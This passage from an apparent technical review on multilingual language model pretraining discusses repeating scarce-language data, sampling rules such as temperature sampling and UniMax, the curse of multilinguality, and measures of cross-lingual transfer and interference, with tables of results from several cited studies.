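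Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case with more than 2,000 training runs. For the language experiments, they limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and French and Swahili to between 50 and 500 million. They mixed one of these languages at a time with English text that never repeated, and varied its share of the mixture. The number of epochs, r, follows from

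r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the scarce language's share, D_total is the length of the run and D_target is the amount of text available in that language.

The number of epochs that gave the lowest loss in the scarce language was as high as 15 to 20, several times the usual limit. In one case, a model with 101 million parameters was trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the best share for a corpus of 50 million German tokens was 9.5%, or around 19 epochs. Beyond the best number of epochs, loss levelled off and then rose. Because this depended on the number of epochs, a share that was safe with a large corpus could be harmful with a small one.

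Sedova and colleagues suggest that new English text throughout training keeps the model from overfitting the repeated text. Text could be repeated more times in longer runs, but fewer times with larger models because they memorise it more easily. Larger models still reached a lower loss than smaller ones before they began to overfit.

Their formula for effective data uses the same saturation curve as ATLAS, with r₁ in place of 1/λ, and adds the fresh English tokens. When they used the formula to choose shares, the median choice wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by experiment. A formula that counted repeated tokens as new wasted 88%. Both saturation functions allow effective data to level off but never fall, so they cannot by themselves explain why loss eventually rises when a run with fixed shares continues.

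The limit of 15 to 20 epochs is not a safe default for a large multilingual model. The biggest model in the language experiments had 539 million parameters, and larger models tolerated fewer epochs. The formula also predicted the largest model's German loss much less accurately when fitted on smaller models (a weighted R² of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect fit) than when fitted for a single size (0.95). Each run had only one scarce language, whereas a real mixture may have hundreds. The researchers made German and French scarce by holding text back, so even the small samples came from a rich and varied web. Many small corpora consist largely of Bible translations or mislabelled pages, and training on those 20 times may help less or do harm.

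The best number of epochs for one language can also be too high for the mixture. Sedova and colleagues looked for the lowest loss in the scarce language, but every extra epoch of its text replaces text in another language. Chung and colleagues tested UniMax with caps of one, five and ten epochs and got average TyDi QA scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8 across nine languages. Repetition did not improve scores in that test, though the differences are small. They expected longer runs to need a higher cap, since a cap of one would leave the smallest languages with almost no share of the mixture.

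Developers who filter strictly and then repeat the remaining data may get better results with a looser filter. In English experiments, Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of documents by quality (26 million tokens) with the larger set between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion training tokens, loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the first set and 2.33 with the second. If this holds in other languages, it is another reason to filter small languages less strictly than English.

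Even with repetition, the smallest languages make up a tiny share of the training data. If a language has 5 million words of text, training on it 20 times amounts to 100 million words, about 0.01% of a trillion-word training run.

### What the large languages lose

Foroutan and colleagues measured how temperature sampling affects performance in English. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb2 and an English corpus, always with 40% English. The other 60% came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest non-English languages, sampled either in their natural proportions or at temperature τ = 3.3. They averaged the test scores over several English benchmarks.

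| Other languages | English loss, natural | English loss, τ = 3.3 | English test score, natural | English test score, τ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Under the natural distribution, English loss was the same with 400 other languages as with 25. Under temperature sampling, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, an increase of about 3% in perplexity. English had the same number of tokens in every run, so the increase must come from the change in the other 60% of the training data.

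The natural distribution looks harmless partly because it hardly changed the training data. In the run with 400 languages, the 200 smallest together made up only about 0.01 billion of the 60 billion non-English tokens. Temperature sampling raised their total to about 7.6 billion and reduced that of the 25 largest from 55 billion to 22 billion. A model trained on the natural distribution can therefore cover 400 languages with almost no harm to English, but half of those languages make up almost none of its training data.

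Foroutan and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher English loss. Temperature sampling takes tokens away from languages related to English, such as German and French, which help the model learn English. It also adds a lot of text from very small corpora, which tends to be noisy. This second explanation fits the labelling errors that Penedo and colleagues found in FineWeb2's small corpora. If it is right, cleaning the small corpora could reduce the harm from including them. Researchers separately dispute how much the number of languages itself harms a model, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality.

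The test scores are harder to interpret. Models trained with temperature sampling scored 5 to 8 points lower than those trained on the natural distribution in every comparison, even with 25 languages, where their English loss was slightly better. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the 25-language models scored 75.1% with the natural distribution and 63.6% with temperature sampling. Help from German and French can't easily explain such a large gap between models that predict English about equally well, so the loss figures are the safer evidence.

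Loss rose more for other large languages than for English, because nothing protected their share of the mixture. When the number of languages grew from 25 to 400, temperature sampling raised their average loss by up to about 0.1. The increase was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues lengthened the runs so that the languages already in the mixture kept all their tokens. Much of the increase therefore came from losing training text to the new languages, and a developer with a larger training budget could avoid that part. Foroutan and colleagues did not test UniMax, and their models are far smaller than current flagship models, so the size of the increase in those models is unknown.

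### Which rules developers use now

Temperature sampling is still the usual choice in published multilingual work. Chen and colleagues describe it as widely used and find that developers who report a temperature tend to choose similar values. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which covers up to 200 languages, uses an exponent of 0.3, practically the same as XLM-R and mT5.

Some researchers choose an English share first, then set the temperature to reach it. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) trains models on eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including English. Under the natural distribution, English would make up 94.3% of the text. The researchers used a low temperature, τ = 1.21, to reduce that share to 89.7% and match the training data of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model.

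UniMax is the main published alternative, and researchers often adapt it. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of adding languages to existing models, caps each language at six epochs because returns fall quickly after four. Training used the Swedish and Persian text once, the Finnish text about 1.8 times, the Estonian text 4.5 times, and the text of every smaller language six times. The UniMax shares that Longpre and colleagues used are also unequal, with English getting more than three times as much as any other language.

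These examples come mostly from researchers and more open developers. The leading companies rarely publish their language shares and may use either rule, set the shares by hand, or use methods they have not described.

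## The curse of multilinguality: many languages in one model

Languages in one model compete for its parameters as well as for training text, so a model of fixed size may get worse at each language as a developer adds others. Researchers call this loss the curse of multilinguality. It is well documented in small models. In models with billions of parameters it looks mild, and much of the apparent harm from adding languages comes from giving the existing ones less text.

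### The experiment behind the name

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, which introduced XLM-R, a Facebook model for 100 languages that learns by filling in hidden words. To measure the effect of adding languages, they trained smaller models of the same kind on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages, always including English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They tested the models on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

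Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for Swahili and Urdu, which have little training text and benefited from the added languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

Conneau and colleagues attribute the fall to limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, so each language has a smaller share of them as more languages are added. At first, a language with little training data gains more from text in related languages than it loses in capacity, but with enough languages the loss exceeds the gain.

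To test this, they made the models wider as they added languages. The wider 30-language model did as well as the 7-language one, but the even wider 100-language model still lagged behind. They attributed this to its vocabulary, because every model had the same 150,000 tokens to divide among its languages. In a separate test with 100 languages, they raised the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the model to keep the total parameter count the same. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%.

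Capacity can run short in other ways. According to *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026), a multilingual model may have to fit more words into the same internal space, or use the same attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) for very different languages.

But adding languages also gave each of the original seven a smaller share of the training. The supply of text mattered at least as much as the number of languages. When Conneau and colleagues trained the 7-language model on Common Crawl instead of Wikipedia, average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.2%, slightly more than it had fallen when 93 languages were added. Accuracy on Swahili rose from 60.8% to 71.2%.

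### Small models with ten extra languages

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects. They trained 1,989 single-language models and 8,454 multilingual ones, covering 252 languages. Each multilingual model was trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens in one target language, plus 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens divided equally among ten other languages. The target language's text and tokenizer stayed the same when the other languages were added, so a change in either cannot explain the results.

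The results are expressed as equivalent amounts of text. Suppose a multilingual model trained on 1 million tokens of Welsh predicts Welsh as well as a Welsh-only model trained on 1.2 million. Adding the other languages then helped as much as adding 20% more Welsh text.

| Text in the target language | Text added in ten other languages | Effect in models of 46 million parameters | Effect in models of 9 million parameters |
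|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | like 33% more text | like 12% more text |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | like 63% less text | like 88% less text |

Adding similar languages produced the 33% gain, while adding dissimilar ones produced a 22% gain. Target languages with 10 million tokens were in between. Adding a billion tokens harmed them in the smaller models but not in the largest. The larger model did better in both rows of the table, which fits the capacity explanation.

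Small languages gain the equivalent of only a third of a million tokens, about the length of a few novels. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that it may often be more practical to find or collect more text in the language itself. A language with a billion tokens loses the equivalent of more than 600 million tokens.

These experiments varied the amount of added text but always added ten languages, so they cannot show how much an eleventh or a hundredth would reduce performance. The models were also tiny. Chang and colleagues expected that a model with enough capacity for tens of high-resource languages would be far too large to be practical.

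Later work suggests that expectation was too pessimistic. Foroutan and colleagues ran a similar test on models of 1.1 billion parameters. They held the text in 29 languages fixed at 90 billion tokens and added up to about 135 billion tokens of English, which brought English to 60% of the mixture. Loss in the other languages hardly changed, and 3-billion-parameter models gave the same result. When they instead fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so that English replaced other text, performance in the other languages worsened once English passed roughly 40%.

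The 1.1-billion-parameter model had about 200 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about 44 for the largest model in Chang and colleagues' test with a billion tokens each of the target language and the other languages. The amount of text per parameter therefore can't by itself explain why the smaller model did worse and the larger one didn't. The kind of text may also matter, since English may not compete with the target language in the same way as a mix of ten languages.

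### A law for adding languages

Longpre and colleagues measured the cost in models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each, and compared them with models for one or two languages. Alongside ATLAS, their law for predicting the effect of a particular mixture, they fitted a simpler one that uses only the number of languages, K:

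L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β

L is the loss in one language, D_t is the number of training tokens in that language and L∞ is the floor on that loss. When K, the number of languages, is 1, the formula becomes the basic scaling law, with its penalties for limited model size and limited text.

The exponent φ describes how the model-size penalty grows with the number of languages. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises this penalty by about 8%. The corresponding exponent for the text penalty, ψ, was −0.04, so the same doubling lowers that penalty by about 3%. On balance, then, training on more languages reduces the amount of its own text each language needs to reach the same loss. The law fits the data well (an R² of at least 0.87), and separate fits for eight languages gave similar exponents.

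Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without making any of the existing ones worse. The cheapest way is to keep each penalty at its old value:

1. The factor K^φ rises to 4^0.11, or 1.16 times its old value. To cancel this, the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters.
2. The factor K^ψ falls to 4^−0.04, or 0.95 times its old value. Each language can therefore reach the same text penalty with 32% fewer tokens.
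3. Four times as many languages with 32% fewer tokens each need 2.74 times as many tokens in total.
4. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times.

The same exponents give the requirements for other expansions.

| Number of languages | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.2 times | 0.83 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
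| 4 times as many | 1.4 times | 0.68 times | 2.74 times | 3.8 times |
| 10 times as many | 1.7 times | 0.53 times | 5.3 times | 9.3 times |

According to this law, putting many languages into one model saves little computation. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the computation of the original. Training the joint model takes 3.8 times as much, a saving of only 4%, and its extra parameters increase the computation needed to run it. The larger benefit is that the joint model needs about a third less text in each language. This matters most for languages with little text, such as Yoruba, because buying more computing power doesn't increase the amount of text available.

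If the developer adds languages without enlarging the model or the training run, the model performs worse in every language. Longpre and colleagues found that the number of languages affected relative loss far more than model size or training length did, and that enlarging the model offset the harm better than training on more tokens. In a separate comparison with UniMax sampling, multilingual training raised the compute needed to reach a given loss most for English. The researchers interpret this as a sign that English benefits less from other languages than those languages benefit from English.

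Giving every language an equal share weakens the experiment. Only the 50-language mixture included languages with very little text, such as Bambara and Ewe, so text scarcity rose with the number of languages. Judging by its UniMax share, Bambara has roughly a thousandth as much text as Swahili, or less than a million tokens. An equal share of a 25-billion-token run would repeat that text hundreds of times. The law does not model repetition separately, so some of the harm attributed to the number of languages may come from overfitting. Because K counts languages, the law also does not cover adding a dialect of a language already in the mixture.

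### Four hundred languages with little harm

Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages is not the main problem. In their 3-billion-parameter models, increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 barely changed English loss. Other large languages did worse under temperature sampling, partly because the added languages replaced some of their training text.

They lengthened some runs to remove that effect. When they went from 25 to 50 languages, the first 25 kept all their earlier tokens, and they did the same at each later step, up to 400. Loss in the existing languages then stayed stable under the natural distribution but still rose under temperature sampling.

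They explain each case differently. Under the natural distribution, they see a "curse of capacity", meaning that a model can absorb only so much text, whatever its language. Under temperature sampling, they blame the noisy text of small corpora, which they call a "curse of data quality", though they did not test this explanation by cleaning those corpora and retraining.

The longer runs also hold less fixed than they seem to, because each step protected the existing languages only relative to the run before it. Under temperature sampling, the 25 largest languages started with 60 billion tokens but had only 25 billion even in the longer 400-language run. No run kept all 60 billion tokens for those languages while also giving hundreds of others a substantial amount.

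The table shows how many of the 60 billion non-English tokens went to each new group of languages in the first run that included it, with the total budget fixed.

| Languages added, by size rank | Tokens under the natural distribution | Tokens under temperature sampling (τ = 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 50 | 4.3 billion | 19.9 billion |
| 51 to 100 | 0.75 billion | 14.4 billion |
| 101 to 200 | 0.09 billion | 10.3 billion |
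| 201 to 400 | 0.01 billion | 7.6 billion |

Under the natural distribution, the last 200 languages averaged about 50,000 tokens each, less than a short novel. Adding so little text could hardly have harmed performance in German or Japanese, and it probably did little for speakers of the added languages. Foroutan and colleagues report loss only for the 200 largest languages, so their results do not show whether the other 200 improved at all, even under temperature sampling, where they averaged 38 million tokens each. The finding that a model can cover 400 languages without performing worse therefore applies mostly to the first 50 or 100 under the natural distribution.

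### How far the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they divided training among languages differently. Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same share, so 98% of a 50-language model's training was on languages other than the one they were testing. Foroutan and colleagues always gave English a 40% share, and under the natural distribution the languages they added last received almost none.

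In Longpre and colleagues' main charts, the total number of tokens also stays the same as languages join. Their law separates the two resulting penalties, one from limited model size and one from having less text per language. If the number of languages quadruples while the model and the total stay fixed, the model-size penalty rises by 16%. The text penalty also rises by about 16%, because each language has lost three quarters of its tokens. Foroutan and colleagues tried to remove the text penalty with their longer runs.

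If the amount of text in a language stays the same, the law predicts that adding other languages will make performance in that language only slightly worse in a model like Foroutan and colleagues', with 3 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of English. Under the constants that Longpre and colleagues fitted to English-only models, going from 25 to 400 languages raises the model-size penalty from 0.090 to 0.122 and lowers the text penalty from 0.151 to 0.136. Loss rises by less than 0.02, or about 2%, compared with the 0% to 1% that Foroutan and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough because it combines constants from two separate fits and extrapolates far beyond 50 languages, but it gives no sign of a serious conflict between the law and the measurements.

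The law also fits the pattern in Chang and colleagues' results. When a language has very little text, the text penalty is large, so reducing it by a few percent outweighs the increase in the model-size penalty from adding languages. When text is plentiful and the model is tiny, the model-size penalty matters more, and adding languages hurts performance.

In some newer experiments, adding languages still lowers scores even when the amount of text per language stays the same. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) trained models that process text as images, with data and compute per language held fixed. Going from four languages to the full set lowered scores in the original four on all five benchmarks. Adding languages in a familiar script lowered scores about as much as adding languages in new scripts. These models have no token vocabulary, so a crowded vocabulary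 cannot explain the drop. A larger model trained on the full set beat the four-language model on every benchmark, so here too more capacity removed the loss.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied a much narrower task, rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance fell by about 40% by the time one model covered 12 languages, even though each new language added data. With total tokens capped, it fell by 52%. The paper concludes that adding data does not make up for the loss, but its design does not separate the effect of having too few parameters from the effect of interference between languages.

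In theory, a model may not need to be huge to handle many languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that an embedding space, in which a model represents pieces of text as points, can keep its quality in every language if its capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 to 1,000 languages would then take only as much extra capacity as going from 10 to 100. The paper still finds a curse in practice, which varies with the data, the compute and the method of evaluation. The proof covers only the structure of the space, so it doesn't establish that training on real text will produce a good one.

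The curse of multilinguality is likely to matter most to people who use small models. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains that some parameters must be specific to each language, so a small model runs out of them sooner. The effect could also reach users of large models through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. This saves time only if the large model accepts most of the draft, so a small model that is weak in a language could slow the large model's answers in that language.

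### Whether better data removes the problem

*ÜberWeb* (2026) supports Foroutan and colleagues' suspicion about noisy text. It argues that many of the losses researchers attribute to limited capacity come from poor data that developers can fix. The paper is from DatologyAI, a company that curates training data for others and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. It compared three versions of each mixture. In the first, both halves were random samples from open corpora, which already had some filtering. In the second, the company curated only the English half, and in the third it curated both. Its curation included filtering more strictly, selecting varied documents and adding machine-written rephrasings.

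Curating only the English half raised scores in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, by 3.9% on average. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40% would become 41.6%. Curating both halves raised those scores by 16.9% over the uncurated version. It also raised English scores by 1.2% on average compared with curating only the English half.

These results show that better text in one language can help another, and that a language gains most from improvements to its own text, but they don't show that the curse of multilinguality is a data problem. Every model was trained on two languages in equal shares, and none of these tests varied the number of languages or included a single-language model for comparison. Better data could raise scores in all languages even if each added language still lowered them. The tests also left out the languages with the noisiest text. Even Hindi, which had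 the fewest tokens of the 13 languages, had about 25 billion.

DatologyAI also trained models on a trillion tokens, of which 7.75% were in the 13 languages, or about 6 billion tokens per language. Its models with 3 and 8 billion parameters matched or beat several open models trained with 4 to 10 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a small share of well-chosen text can be enough to train a competitive multilingual model. But those open models differ in more than their data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation or show how much the languages compete with each other.

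### Giving languages their own parameters

If languages compete for parameters, a developer can give them separate ones. Three designs do this in different ways:

- **Language modules.** X-MOD, a 2022 design, adds small components that only one language uses and keeps the rest of the model shared. Foroutan and colleagues note that its developers studied 75 languages with a model of 270 million parameters.
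- **Separate expert models.** X-ELM, which Blevins and colleagues introduced in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), trains several models, each on a subset of the languages. According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), these outperformed jointly trained models across 16 languages.
- **Mixture-of-experts.** Here a single model contains many blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without using them all at every step. Trinity Large, a model trained partly on DatologyAI's data, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token.

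Complete separation would also remove the benefits of sharing, which small languages need most. *Group then Scale* (2025) therefore gives similar languages a common group of experts. After further pretraining, its models predicted text better than an ordinary model given further pretraining without the added experts, and were better at learning tasks from examples in the prompt. The method first has to finetune the model on each language to measure which ones are similar. The compute needed for this step grows in proportion to the number of languages, which could be a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to cover hundreds.

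Changing the order in which languages are introduced takes fewer resources, but it doesn't seem to help. Foroutan and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter models that saw all languages from the start with models that began with English, with four large languages, or with English followed by the other three. Whenever new languages were added, loss in the existing ones rose temporarily. By the end, the average loss in the remaining languages was about the same for every order. English did better in some runs, but those runs also used more English text.

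It is harder to tell whether mixture-of-experts models reduce competition between languages or are simply larger. If experts improve a 10-language model as much as a 200-language one, they make the model better without reducing how much each added language worsens performance in the others. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* points out that earlier successes did not settle this question. It separates the two effects by varying the number of experts, the number of active parameters and the number of languages independently in 64 model configurations, and fits a scaling law to 26,300 measurements of loss in individual languages.

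## Which languages help or hinder one another

A developer can infer little about how one language will affect another from the number of languages in a model. Swedish text helps a model learn Norwegian, for example, while text in other languages slows that learning. To choose a mixture, a developer needs to know which languages produce cross-lingual transfer and which produce interference, and the answer depends partly on how researchers measure the effect.

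### Measuring one language's effect on another

Longpre and colleagues compare two models of the same size. One trains only on a target language, and the other splits its training equally between the target and a second language, called the source. The transfer score is

score = (2 × d − b) / d

where d is the number of tokens the single-language model has read at a chosen point, and b is the number the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss in the target language. For models with 2 billion parameters, they set d at 42 billion tokens.

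| Tokens the bilingual model needs | Of these, in the target language | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | 1 | source text is as useful as target text |
| 75.6 billion | 37.8 billion | 0.2 | source text saves 10% of the target text |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | source text has no effect |
| 100.8 billion | 50.4 billion | −0.4 | the model needs 20% more target text |

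Their full matrix covers 38 languages, which would take 703 bilingual models to measure directly. They measured only 80 scores directly (their appendix says 90) and estimated the rest by training a multilingual model further on one language at a time and recording how its loss changed in the others. They then fitted a statistical model to the measured pairs to convert these changes into transfer scores. It explained 85% of the variation in measured scores left out of the fitting. But the measured pairs involve only ten languages, all with fairly plentiful text, so nobody has checked the estimates for languages with little text.

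In *Interference Matrix* (2025), Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues used small two-layer models, which learn by filling in hidden words, so that they could test every pair of languages instead of estimating the effects. They trained one model for each of 83 languages and one for every pair, almost 3,500 in all. They scored each language's effect on another as the relative change in loss. If a model's loss in Greek is 2.0 when it trains on Greek alone and 2.2 when it also trains on Tamil, Tamil's effect on Greek is (2.0 − 2.2) / 2.0, or −0.10.

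Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so a bilingual model presumably trained on each language for only about half of them. The score therefore combines interference with the effect of less training in the target language. This makes a score of zero harder to reach and may partly explain why all but one of the roughly 6,800 scores were negative. The exception was Bosnian, which improved slightly when the model also trained on Croatian.

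### Dividing the credit among several languages

Scores for pairs of languages don't show what a language contributes to a larger mixture. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the participants. For example, to find out how much Chinese, Japanese and Spanish text each help a model predict Chinese, researchers could train a model on each combination of the three and record how far its loss on Chinese falls.

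| Training languages | Fall in Chinese loss |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 6.0 |
| Japanese | 3.0 |
| Spanish | 1.0 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 6.4 |
| Chinese and Spanish | 6.2 |
| Japanese and Spanish | 3.2 |
| All three | 6.4 |

The three languages can be added in six orders. Japanese comes first in two of them and adds 3.0 each time. It adds 0.4 when it comes second after Chinese, 2.2 when it comes second after Spanish, and 0.2 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The Shapley value of Japanese is the average of these six gains, 1.5. The same method gives 4.5 for Chinese and 0.4 for Spanish, and the three values add up to the total gain of 6.4.

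Most of the credit for Japanese comes from orders in which the model sees Japanese before Chinese. When Chinese comes first, Japanese adds at most 0.4, and this figure matters more to a developer who already has plenty of Chinese text. Cao and colleagues' method also gives each language its own fixed amount of text, so languages do not compete for a token budget. All the values they measured were positive, which does not contradict the negative scores for pairs.

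Exact Shapley values for seven languages require 127 trained models, but an approximation from a single training run had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact values. The values hardly changed when model size increased from 50 million to 243 million parameters. The researchers use these values in a scaling law that predicts the effect of a mixture.

### Script, family and direction

Sharing a script appears to matter more than belonging to the same language family. In Longpre and colleagues' matrix, the average score is −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so the average pair interferes in both cases, but less when the script is shared. At these scores, a bilingual model would need about 47 billion tokens of target text with a same-script partner and 50 billion with a different-script one, compared with 42 billion for a single-language model. Longpre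 and colleagues suggest that a shared script reduces interference mainly because the languages can share tokens. The pairs that clearly help each other, such as Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay, usually share both script and family.

Other experiments support the importance of script. Alastruey and colleagues found less interference between languages with the same script but no similar pattern for language families. Cao and colleagues trained two models on 100 billion tokens, half of them Chinese. The other half was almost all Japanese for one model and almost all Spanish for the other. The model trained with Japanese predicted Chinese better. The three languages belong to different families, but Japanese writing uses many Chinese characters.

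Urdu and Hindi are very close in speech but use different scripts, which may hinder transfer between them. Longpre and colleagues report strongly negative transfer between Urdu and every other language they considered, and they report the same for Pashto. However, Urdu and Pashto both have relatively little text, and their transfer scores are estimates, so script may not be the main cause.

English is among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the matrix, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and Hebrew with 11. Hebrew's rank is odd because hardly any other language uses its script, and Alastruey and colleagues found that Semitic languages, which include Hebrew, tend to harm others more than most. Hebrew's scores are also estimates, and its high rank may be an error.

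Transfer often works in only one direction. Across all pairs in Longpre and colleagues' matrix, the correlation between the two directions is −0.11, so whether one language helps another is almost no guide to the reverse. Close relatives are an exception. French and Spanish have similar effects on each other, as do Russian and Ukrainian, whereas Chinese and Persian do not. In Alastruey and colleagues' small models, Welsh did little harm to other languages but was harmed a lot by them.

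Low-resource languages generally suffered and caused more interference in those experiments, even though every language had a million sentences. The researchers suspect that the text in these languages was of lower quality, and Foroutan and colleagues explain the harm from small corpora the same way.

Languages also interfere with one another less in larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that English text made it harder for small models to learn Chinese, but that this effect moved towards zero as the models grew. The benefit of Spanish for Portuguese increased modestly. Matrices from small models therefore probably exaggerate how much languages harm one another in today's largest models.

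Which partner languages are chosen can matter less than how many there are. Alastruey and colleagues used the scores from their small models to choose partners for Greek, then trained larger, 24-layer models and tested them on classifying short texts.

| Training languages | Accuracy in Greek |
|---|---|
| Greek only | 49.2% |
| Greek and one low-interference language | 44.1% |
| Greek and one high-interference language | 40.3% |
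| Greek and four low-interference languages | 36.1% |
| Greek and four high-interference languages | 35.8% |

Choosing partner languages well added about 4 percentage points with one partner, but only 0.3 with four. Dutch and Burmese gained 2 points or less from a better single partner. The scores predict which partners are worse, but they are of limited use for planning a mixture of many languages.

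### English and Russian as helper languages

Most developers include a lot of English in their training data, so it matters whether English also helps the languages whose text it replaces. When Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages fell only once English made up more than about 40% of the data.

By then the other languages had lost 40 billion tokens. If English taught the model nothing about them, that reduction would raise their penalty for limited text by about a fifth under the basic scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. The English text therefore probably made up for some of the missing text.

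Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether a related language helps more than English. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on two groups of languages. One group was mostly Slavic, with languages such as Ukrainian, Polish and Czech. The other was written in Cyrillic and also included Kazakh and Tajik. As the helper language, they used English, Russian or an equal mix of the two.

English and Russian worked about equally well as helper languages when the helper made up no more than half of the training data. At about 60% and above, Russian was slightly better. Mixing the two gave the lowest loss in both groups.

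This result is surprising if script matters as much as the matrices suggest, because Russian shares its script with every language in the Cyrillic group. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English makes up for its distance from these languages because its web text covers more subjects and is more standardised. Similarity matters more when a language has very little text. Their experiment compares two corpora as well as two languages, so better Russian text might change the result.

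### Skills, words and facts

A lower loss does not show what a model has learned from another language. General skills seem to carry over fairly easily, but vocabulary and facts do so less reliably.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied documents that contain more than one language. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English paired with French, German or Spanish, using 60 billion tokens per language. In one version they removed all mixed-language documents, about 2% of the corpus. They then put back only parallel documents, which give the same content in both languages, or only code-switching documents, which mix languages without translating.

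| Training text | Translation quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Only parallel documents put back | 20.2 |
| Only code-switching documents put back | 12.4 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Parallel documents made up only about 14% of the mixed-language documents, or 0.3% of the corpus, yet restored most of the lost quality. Many came from dictionaries, bilingual thesis abstracts and translated websites.

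The model trained without mixed-language documents often failed to translate at all. Asked to translate from English into German, it wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on the full corpus. When it did write German, it often kept the general meaning but lost details, such as the word "immediately".

Scores for other abilities, including reasoning and understanding, stayed close to those of the full-corpus model. On one test of answering questions about a passage in another language, the score fell from 30.4 to 27.5, and on another it rose slightly. Shao and colleagues found a likely reason in the models' internal representations, which were still similar for sentences with the same meaning in two languages but matched less well for individual words. The researchers tested only major languages in the Latin script, so models may need parallel text for more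 than translation when languages are less alike.

Facts are harder to transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text after removing every mention of the people and things in the test questions. Any correct answer in Persian then had to come from what the model had learned in English. Only a small fraction of the facts transferred, and most of those were general knowledge. Facts related to Persian transferred much less often, so this kind of transfer would help Persian speakers least with knowledge specific to them.

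A model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it in the language of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that searching for an answer through other languages improved fact recall in every model it tested. Newer models that reason before answering also have trouble retrieving facts across scripts, according to *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026).

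### Languages with few close relatives

These findings suggest that speakers of languages such as Georgian, Lao and Khmer are at a disadvantage beyond the shortage of text in their own languages. Few or no large languages share their scripts, so a model has less related text to learn from. Catalan speakers benefit from the large supply of Spanish text, but Georgian has no related language with that much text. A model can still learn general skills from English, so it might summarise a Lao news article reasonably well but translate it poorly and know little about the places it mentions. This is an inference, because the experiments on translation and facts did not include such languages.

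People who speak a dialect of a large language should be better served, since their dialect usually shares its script and most of its words. None of these studies measured transfer between dialects, though. The closest case is Bosnian and Croatian, and even there the benefit was slight.

Transfer scores could also give developers a reason to leave out isolated languages. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that removing "harmful" languages can improve a multilingual model. They tested adding one language at a time to a mixture of Spanish, Dutch, Albanian and Italian. Adding Greek or Lao instead of English or Hausa lowered accuracy in the original four languages by 0 to 1.5 percentage points. Leaving Lao out would probably lower the model's accuracy for Lao speakers by far more than that.

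## Scaling laws that predict the effect of a mixture

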